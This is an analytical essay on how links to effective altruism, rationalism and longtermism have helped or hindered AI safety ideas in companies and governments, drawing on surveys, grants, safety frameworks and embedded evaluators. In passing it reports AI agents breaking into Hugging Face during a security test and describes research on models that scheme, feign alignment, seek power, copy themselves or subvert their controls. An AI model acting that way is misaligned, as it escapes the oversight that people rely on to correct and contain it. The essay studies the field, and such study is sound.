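# How ties to effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism affect the adoption of AI safety ideas in companies and governments

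## The movements, and what it means for a safety idea to be adopted

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The rationalists are a community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong and studies how to reason well. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. People from these overlapping circles did, funded and publicly argued for much of the early work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and governments have since adopted some of their proposals and rejected others, and observers disagree about how much ties to these movements influenced those decisions.

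The meaning of "AI safety" is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including harm from biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. They also show that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, to mean work on catastrophic risk from future systems. The dispute over effective altruism is mostly about this narrower kind of work, so "AI safety" here means work on severe harm and on the loss of human control over AI. Research on present harms such as discrimination and surveillance is usually called "AI ethics" by the people who do it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* notes that commentators often present the two groups as opposed.

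### Where the movements came from

Effective altruism began in Oxford. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities they can find. Sixty-four people joined in the first year. A careers-advice project, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011, and the two projects needed a shared legal entity. Seventeen people voted on its name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". MacAskill thought the idea was too abstract to catch on. The movement's early causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

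The rationalists gathered online, and later in person around San Francisco. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started writing on a blog called Overcoming Bias in 2006, and in 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new forum, LessWrong. The essays teach readers to watch for errors of judgement that psychologists have documented and to revise their beliefs using Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Yudkowsky's interest in AI came before the essays. He had already helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he hoped that people who reasoned better would see the danger of AI and that some of them would donate.

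Longtermism is the newest of the names. MacAskill proposed it in 2017 because "people interested in x-risk reduction" was a clumsy way to describe a philosophy. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) The core argument is that if future people count as much as we do, a small change in humanity's odds of survival matters enormously, because the future has room for vastly more people than are alive today. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting the billion years for which Earth may stay habitable gives humanity an expected future of a million years. Someone who discounts future welfare at 1.5% a year, as economists often do, avoids this conclusion, because a person living 500 years from now then counts for less than a thousandth as much as a person today. "Strong" longtermism makes the long-term future *the* key priority.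 PhilPapers, a bibliography of philosophy, lists many papers on whether the view holds under aversion to risk and various rival theories of value.

Longtermism does not settle what anyone should do about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks faster economic and technological progress is among the best ways to improve the long run, which is nearly the opposite of arguing for caution. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists. As MacAskill himself pointed out, the interests of people alive today are reason enough to act for anyone who thinks extinction this century is fairly likely and preventable.

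### Overlap and disagreement

Effective altruism and rationalism drew members from each other. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through the rationalist forum LessWrong. By 2020 the figure had fallen to 8%. Of 3,060 LessWrong users who answered a survey in 2016, only 22% called themselves effective altruists.

Prominent people in these movements sometimes dispute ideas associated with them. The philosopher Peter Singer did as much as anyone to popularise effective altruism, but in 2021 he warned that viewing the world in terms of extinction risk can make present suffering seem trivial. Hanson, a founding figure of the rationalist blogs, has argued against Yudkowsky since 2008 that a single AI system is unlikely to leap ahead of everyone else and take over.

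The same split runs through the membership. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses. Roughly 70% of respondents made AI risks a top or near-top priority, and roughly 70% gave global health and poverty the same standing. When the survey asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, the answers fell into two clusters, for and against. On average respondents would have given 35% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 37% to near-term help for people, according to Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

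*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a similar result from a survey of about 250 people who spend more than five hours a week on an EA cause. About 30% thought the movement's shift towards longtermism was good, and about 35% did not. The survey's organisers concluded that active members are lukewarm about longtermism. Moss replied that they are divided, with the most engaged members leaning towards AI and pandemics. Moss's reading seems better supported, because his samples are larger and the pattern holds among the several hundred respondents who work for EA organisations. On either reading, officials who assume that an effective altruist is a longtermist will often be wrong.

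### How concern about AI gathered there

The worry is older than any of these groups. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if we start a machine we cannot interrupt, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

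Academic AI researchers mostly left the matter alone for the next half century, and amateurs took it up. A wiki page written in January 2003 for a mailing list on superhuman AI was titled "EffectiveAltruism", eight years before the Oxford vote. Its author advised readers that $1,000 would do more good funding work on the coming of superhuman intelligence than going to an AIDS foundation. The Oxford movement's method later favored the same work, because effective altruists look for large problems that few others are working on, and in 2010 hardly anyone was working on this one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then gave the argument an academic form.

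A field grew from there, largely outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. *Field building* traces how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions held that ecosystem together. A student could read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and keep reading the forums' papers. Donors close to the movement helped fund the field. For part of 2022 they included the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud after his exchange collapsed.

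Senior scientists have since reached similar fears by other routes. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, began to warn in the 2010s that machines pursuing badly chosen objectives could escape control. He is only partly independent of the movement, since he spoke at an effective altruist conference in 2015. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods behind modern AI, voiced alarm publicly in 2023 after watching their own field progress. An official can hear much the same warning from an effective altruist or from a prize-winning computer scientist with no stake in the movement.

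### The opponents' vocabulary

"Doomer" is a usually hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe. It covers both people who put the chance at one in ten and Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods. Opponents often use it interchangeably with "effective altruist", although that term describes an allegiance rather than an opinion. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with links to effective altruism that press for tougher regulation, as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

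Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022, with a name chosen to mock effective altruism. Its followers want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. They see technological growth as the main source of human welfare, and they expect attempts to restrain AI to concentrate power in governments and a few large firms. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen listed that pseudonym among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

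### Who effective altruists are

The 2024 EA Survey drew 2,078 respondents. About 69% were men and 75% were white, and the median age was 31. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre-right, while 7% were libertarian. These seem to be the newest figures available, as *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) still relied on them in September 2026. The left's lead was larger in the *EA Survey 2022*, at 76.6% to 2.9% among 3,567 respondents. Part of the change may be due to people moving to the centre. Among respondents tracked across both surveys, 11% of those on the centre-left in 2022 called themselves centrists in 2024.

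Nobody knows how well these samples represent the movement, since there is no list of its members and less engaged people probably answer surveys less often. Rationalists look somewhat different politically. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, 32% chose "liberal", 25% "libertarian" and 22% "social democrat".

The movement has about fifteen members on the left for every one on the right, which makes politicisation easier. Politicisation is the process by which a position on an issue comes to mark membership of a party or camp. The imbalance isn't evidence about whether the movement's forecasts are correct. Nolan and Forlini add that the members' youth and education make it easy to caricature the movement as elitist.

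### Four levels of adoption

People who argue about whether AI safety has "won" in a company or government often have different degrees of adoption in mind. The least demanding is verbal endorsement. In May 2023, for example, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a nonbinding, one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

Giving a safety idea staff and budget is a bigger commitment than endorsing it. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, which shows how easily a company can reverse this kind of commitment.

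The next form of adoption is a rule that can delay or stop a release. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched dangerous capabilities with required safeguards and committed the company to delay a release or pause training if the safeguards were not ready. Such documents are called frontier safety frameworks. They bind a company's product teams, but the company's leaders write them and can change them.

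Law is the form of adoption that is hardest to undo. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents, whether or not the companies' leaders believe in those risks.

The levels are ranked by how strongly they commit a company or government, which may not match how much effect they have. A strong team that the chief executive listens to may prevent more harm than a vague statute. But the levels help distinguish different kinds of adoption. For example, a president who mocks "doomers" while his officials test models for dangerous capabilities has rejected the language of AI safety but kept the staff who work on it.

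### The source effect

To say that the association helps or hurts is to make a comparison. Take one proposal and one audience, and present the proposal with a tie to effective altruism and then without it. The source effect is the difference in how well the audience receives it:

source effect = acceptance with the tie − acceptance without the tie

Suppose 60% of a group of legislators would back an incident-reporting bill from an unknown author, but only 50% would back the same bill if they knew an EA-funded group had drafted it. The source effect is then minus ten percentage points. It might well be positive among engineers who chose their careers on the advice of 80,000 Hours.

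A "tie" can mean funding, past membership, a person's description of themselves or an opponent's accusation, and these do not always coincide. Scribner notes that *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, while neither Dario Amodei, its chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once used the name and now say only that they work on AI safety.

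Experimenters can hold a proposal fixed and vary the name on it, but real cases rarely allow that comparison. A bill from an EA-funded group is likely to differ from a rival bill in its requirements as well as its authorship, and it has its own donors, lobbyists and enemies. The audience's interests also change. Nolan and Forlini report that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism while it feared losing ground to China and feared that an AI slowdown would cause a stock market crash. An official who rejected a safety proposal at that time could have been reacting to its link with effective altruism, its claim about risk or its economic cost, and the rejection alone would not show which.

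The source effect is also only part of a movement's influence. If effective altruists wrote a proposal that nobody else would have written, they may have done much to advance it even though their name lost it votes. Evidence that the label repels people therefore does not show that AI safety would have advanced further if the movement had never existed.

There are four competing views of how the association with these movements affects AI safety. The first is that the movements brought safety into the AI companies by providing money, staff and founders that no one else was supplying. Others believe that the association now holds safety back, because sound proposals meet resistance they would not face under another name. Many critics reply that they object to the ideas themselves, and would do so whatever label their proponents used. The last view is that the label is a pretext in fights over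 money and power that would go on without it.

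## The view that the movements brought safety into the companies

Defenders of the movements argue that without the movements, industry would have adopted less safety work, and adopted it later. A company that sells AI has little commercial reason to study a disaster that may be years away and would mostly harm people who are not its customers, and universities and governments had also done little work on the problem. To test the defenders' claim, we need to know whether the movements' money, people and ideas reached the companies, and whether anyone else would have supplied similar support.

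### Money

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance work with one other director. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The staff also hoped that a leading laboratory would make safety work more respectable and give safety researchers better careers.

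The two organisations were already close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant page disclosed all of this. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that the two organisations validated each other through the deal, which gave OpenAI standing as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute received an eighth as much that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

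The board seat's effect is hard to determine. In a forum discussion titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had talked to Karnofsky about it said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that influence on a board is difficult to demonstrate. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, two years before it briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

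Money from the movements mattered more to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on existential risk for years, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, supplied about $500 million of a $580 million round the following year. Both were investments, unlike the OpenAI grant, and conventional investors might have supplied some of the money instead. One such investor, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, joined the first round.

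Smaller grants built up the research groups from which companies later hired. Open Philanthropy gave Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley about $2.6 million for computing, and gave about $710,000 to extend MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. Estimates collected in *Field Building Analysis* put philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024, and the field's size at about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them technical. Funding has probably grown a lot since then. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than half of the estimated philanthropic funding for the whole field in 2024.

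### People

The 80,000 Hours job board has directed people who worry about AI towards jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Courses and fellowships prepare them for those jobs. *Field Building Analysis* reports that 37% of the people who took one 2022 course from the training organisation BlueDot went on to work full-time in AI safety. That figure doesn't show how many of them the course persuaded, because people who sign up for a course on AI safety are already unusually likely to want such a job.

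Personal contact may matter more than coursework. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an organiser of online programmes said people often traced their careers to direct encouragement from someone they had met, frequently at a workshop. The essay argues that many recent hires at METR, Anthropic's safety teams and similar organisations would do more good by recruiting others. This advice makes sense only if the supply of recruits depends on deliberate effort by people already in the field.

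Some senior people also moved from the funder to the companies. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in early 2025. Joe Carlsmith followed that November to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model and main product, and the "constitution" that describes how it should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) looks back on his nearly seven years with a team that investigated whether advanced AI would come soon, develop fast, transform the economy and turn out badly. He had written long reports on AI systems that seek power and on systems that scheme against their developers. Few companies would have had an obvious reason to pay for those reports in 2019.

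### How a capability threshold reached the companies

Frontier safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must have further safeguards in place. One such threshold covers AI that can do AI research, out of concern that progress might become too fast for people to supervise. This concern draws on Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at length on their blog in 2008.

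Open Philanthropy's researchers developed the blog argument into a research programme. Carlsmith's colleague Tom Davidson modelled how quickly AI could accelerate its own development, and Ajeya Cotra posted to LessWrong a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Forecasts like these gave people a reason to watch for AI's ability to speed up its own development, but nobody yet had a good way to measure it.

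Christiano had meanwhile left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC's evaluations team tested the model for signs that it could gather resources and copy itself. ARC warned that to make a reliable judgement, it would need to test the final version and do its own additional training of the model, according to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. The team, now called METR, has described its early work with companies as "informal" pilots.

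In September 2023 the team published a general description of responsible scaling policies. Anthropic released its own policy the same month and credited the team's framework with inspiring it. In 2024 Anthropic revised its policy to make the automation of AI research one of its thresholds, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted versions of the same idea. The British and South Korean governments helped the practice spread by persuading companies at a 2024 summit to promise such policies. By February 2025 METR's list of published safety policies covered eight companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. Most of these companies have no particular connection to effective altruism.

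In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR later agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside evaluator could now disagree with a company about its own models on a question that hobbyists had argued about on a blog in 2008.

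### What an outside study found

The most detailed outside study of how these ideas spread is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. It treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the research began in 2022 with the recipients of grants from FTX's charitable fund. The team interviewed people in the field and studied the places where they met and published, including the 80,000 Hours website.

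The study describes four mechanisms. Online community-building brings people in and directs them to jobs, while forecasting makes the work seem urgent. Research papers spread quickly because authors often post them on forums without peer review, and prize competitions draw outsiders to problems the community has chosen. The mechanisms reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that danger will come soon gives a student on a forum a reason to change careers, and the student may then write papers that inform the next forecast. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them called themselves effective altruists or believed in longtermism.

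Ahmed, a critic of the field, told Overthink that its ideas would not have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropies, and that the field has trouble pointing to specific improvements in safety. Her evidence for the movements' influence is more persuasive because she is not a supporter. But she and her colleagues studied only one community, and their interviews cannot show what the companies would have done without it.

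### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Two months later Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to six evaluators from METR. Anthropic compares their terms to those of examiners stationed inside large banks. It cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions.

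In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. The report also discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the details could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

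OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement with Goodfire looks much like contract work.

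Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

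The evaluators differ in how much they owe to the movements:

| Evaluator | Works with | Origins | Movement roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, OpenAI | Grew out of Christiano's ARC | Strong |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Began in 2023 under the sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research group | Strong |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Biosecurity nonprofit; Open Philanthropy has funded it | Substantial |
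| Transluce | OpenAI | Nonprofit that Steinhardt co-founded with Sarah Schwettmann of MIT | Partial: academic founders, one with Open Philanthropy grants |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Start-up with venture capital | Weak |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Global consulting firm | None |

Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic, has no movement roots either. Apollo's subject matter shows its movement roots as clearly as its sponsor does. Apollo Research (2024) described its focus as "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning systems that behave well to hide other aims. Researchers developed that concept in a 2019 paper, which they also published as a series of forum posts.

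When the companies needed outsiders who could investigate a model's motives, they turned mainly to organisations that the movements' money and people had helped to build. One explanation is experience, since METR and Apollo had worked with these companies for years. Companies might also prefer to give access to people who share their staff's outlook and friends, and such people could be slower to reach damaging conclusions. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence against that worry, although Anthropic's control over redactions limits how far outsiders can check.

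### Would others have done it anyway?

Engineers developed much of the method needed for AI safety long before AI safety became a concern. In commercial aviation, designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and nuclear regulators require several independent layers of protection. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment researchers should adopt the same principle, that more severe and irreversible failures call for stronger evidence. Anthropic also drew on this tradition when it loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens.

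But the engineers did not bring these methods to advanced AI themselves. Navaie traces the idea of alignment as a separate, preventive research agenda to Bostrom, and then to papers by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark in 2015 and by Amodei and colleagues in 2016. Some of this academic work also came from people tied to the movements. Dewey had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others.

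Movement researchers also did not absorb everything the engineers could have taught them. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample the true share could be as high as 28%. Still, a field led by aviation or nuclear engineers might have demanded outside verification sooner, though it might also have started later.

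Even without these movements, AI ethics researchers would probably have pushed companies towards some kind of audit. They had exposed errors in commercial face recognition by 2018 and proposed internal auditing procedures by 2020. Their audits concerned discrimination and other present harms, and seem unlikely to have led to a test for whether a model can copy itself. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 similarly focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations.

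Without the movements, inspectors would have had to develop their methods after an emergency had begun, whereas METR's staff had been practising since before GPT-4. Events would still have led companies and governments to take up AI safety eventually. ChatGPT's release alarmed scientists and ministers who had never read LessWrong, and after the Hugging Face break-in any government would have wanted someone to inspect the laboratories. Accenture's involvement suggests that ordinary firms enter this work once there is demand for it.

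The movements therefore seem to have provided a head start of several years, which varies by danger. It is probably largest for deception and loss of control by AI systems, where nobody else had a programme ready. It is smaller for AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which security agencies already had their own reasons to worry about.

### The charge that the movements fed the race

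The same channels helped to create the companies whose competition, according to many people who fear AI, now makes it dangerous. DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Tallinn invested as well. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Tallinn and FTX then financed a third competitor, Anthropic. Safety research also sometimes improved these companies' products. Christiano helped develop a way to train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He meant it as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract a mass market.

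Defenders answer that others would have built the technology anyway. On the OpenAI grant, the commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* had gone back to messages from 2016 and put "effectively 0%" on the possibility that OpenAI would not have started without it. The likelier result was an earlier round of fundraising or larger gifts from other donors. Another participant disagreed, comparing research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. After *n* draws, the chance of at least one such result is

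1 − 0.99ⁿ

If OpenAI could have used the full $1 billion that its founders had pledged, 30 more draws would have made almost no difference. But OpenAI later said that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. If the total was about $135 million, the grant raised the chance of success from 65% to 74%. The 1% is invented, so the nine-point gain only illustrates that a grant can matter to a company that would have existed without it.

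Defenders say that the movements made a great difference to safety and very little difference to the race. These claims could both be true, because powerful AI had eager buyers and safety research did not. That explanation works well for the years after 2022, when investors were competing to fund AI companies, but less well for 2010, when few people would fund an attempt to build general AI and the movements' friends were among those who did.

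A better reply is that a safety-minded company at the frontier can change what its rivals do. Several large developers published policies similar to Anthropic's, and Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators as a response to Anthropic's promise to do the same. A research institute without a leading model could not have put that kind of pressure on OpenAI. But Anthropic must stay near the frontier to keep that influence, and METR's findings suggest that it is now using AI to speed up AI research, the process that early rationalists feared most. White notes that Dario Amodei has asked for a legal limit on the speed of that process. If governments adopt one that works, the case for having joined the race becomes much stronger. Until then, the head start in safety has to be weighed against any time to prepare that was lost because the movements' own companies sped up AI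 development.

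## The view that the association holds safety back

Many of the people who make this argument work in AI safety themselves. They accept that the movements gave the field its start, but think the connection has since become a burden. The argument goes as follows:

1. People judge a proposal partly by who makes it.
2. Many of the officials, executives and researchers who decide what happens to safety proposals see effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists as odd, elitist or discredited.
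3. They recognise safety proposals as coming from these movements.
4. They therefore reject some sound proposals that they would accept from someone else.

Testing the first premise, that people judge a proposal partly by its source, requires experiments. Attitudes toward the movements are easier to measure, but a poll of the general public is weak evidence about the few thousand people whose decisions matter most. Researchers also need to show that these people know about the tie, because someone who despises effective altruism can't hold it against a bill without knowing that effective altruists helped write it. Showing that the association holds safety back requires examples of proposals that failed narrowly and would have passed without the tie.

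The size of the effect also depends on how many people know about the association. Suppose a quarter of a legislature's members know who funded the drafters of a bill, and this makes them 20 percentage points less likely to support it. Overall support then falls by five points, which would defeat the bill only in a close vote. The effect could be much larger if those members include the committee's chair.

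The association could do harm through stigma, through language that outsiders can't assess, or through a closed network that looks like coordination.

### Stigma after FTX

Bankman-Fried was the best-known example of "earning to give", the effective altruist practice of taking a high-paying job to donate the income. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, people who shared his philosophy came under suspicion too. His fraud had no bearing on whether AI systems might escape human control, so a legislator who opposed a safety bill because of the fraud would be making the mistake the argument describes.

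Few members of the public seem to connect effective altruism with FTX. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a collection of survey results from June 2023, reports that 13 of 233 university students who had encountered effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried in interviews. About 99% of Americans who knew of the movement did not mention FTX. But people who knew of both had a much lower opinion of effective altruism, by about 1.5 standard deviations, with large uncertainty. This last result is the most relevant here because officials and AI researchers are probably more likely than students to know of both.

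Members reacted more strongly than the public. Their average satisfaction with the movement fell by 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale, and more than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. New Giving What We Can pledges were about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022, although the loss of FTX's money may explain some of the fall. In a later survey by Rethink Priorities, 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it had in response to FTX's collapse.

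A reader of the 2023 results asked whether anyone had studied machine-learning researchers or the Bay Area technology scene, where people were more likely to know about the movement, and was told that no such study seemed to be planned. The compilers had heard that FTX "spooked" people in policy more than others, but had no data on it. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about these groups, the audience that matters most to the argument.

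### Language that outsiders cannot assess

A good argument can also fail because listeners cannot tell that it is good. AI safety researchers talk about "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and "HPMOR", Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction. They often publish on LessWrong, where commenters may scrutinize the work closely, but outsiders do not know which commenters to trust.

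David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has described the reasons safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, they say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are too busy. Krueger also warned LessWrong's users that some established academics read the forum and conclude that its members are very confident and know very little.

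Marius Hobbhahn, now head of Apollo Research, ran into this problem as a doctoral student in Tübingen. In *Lessons learned from talking to greater than 100 academics*, he recalls that doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously but did take papers seriously, even ones that had not been peer-reviewed. If his experience is typical, presenting safety ideas in papers would be an easy way to remove part of this barrier.

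Navaie's July 2026 paper proposes eight research standards, under which alignment researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. Reviewers would score a paper from zero to two on each standard. In his pilot sample of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but only one passed his test for transparency, so most gave outsiders little means of checking their work. The standards would help readers who don't know a paper's author, but probably not those who already distrust the author's associates.

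### A network that looks like coordination

Paul Christiano's connections show why outsiders might worry about conflicts of interest in the field. Transformer describes him as head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has a history with OpenAI and METR, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. People who spoke to Transformer thought that the field generally handles such conflicts in good faith, but an official who discovers them one at a time may reasonably wonder whether there are more.

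Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement's years of lobbying executives and policymakers in closed-door meetings created distrust on all sides. It quotes a former Biden official who said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, says outsiders find it hard to trust the AI safety field's stated motives when its behaviour looks the same as deliberate power-seeking.

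Some of this distrust is sensible. Five endorsements from people who share a funder, forecasts and friends are weaker evidence than five independent ones, even if everyone is honest. But discounting the endorsements doesn't justify rejecting the proposal, which may still be sound.

The network also has few ties to people who might have vouched for it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that safety and ethics researchers work separately, and attributed the divide to disagreements over risk, evidence and moral priority. If that is right, more contact alone would not unite the two groups.

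### What insiders say against their own field

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes the field had made. Nine said it relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, such as those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular; two of them complained about its treatment of AI ethics, two about its distance from universities and two about its jargon. Six thought it communicated badly. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, said the field's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

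People rarely criticise their own side without reason, so these complaints deserve some weight. But the experts disagreed. Four said some voices in the field push views that are too extreme or weird, while Krueger thought safety researchers were too timid about saying that AI might take over. The questions were open-ended, so the counts are minimums and, as a commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* pointed out, don't show what the other experts thought. Another commenter, on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, considered the 17 experts culturally close to Open Philanthropy. Their answers are better evidence about the field's habits than about how outsiders react to those habits.

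The most common complaint, that the field's case was too theoretical, also fits the liability argument badly. If the complaint was right, outsiders who hesitated were responding to the quality of the case and not to the people making it. Evan Hubinger, one of the 17, defended the early theory by arguing that researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. That excuses the researchers, but it did not give a sceptical academic in 2015 any more evidence.

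### What machine-learning researchers say

The largest set of interviews predates FTX's collapse. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them selected from submissions to two leading conferences. About 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. Gates asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five researchers accepted the argument at some point in the conversation and 40 did not.

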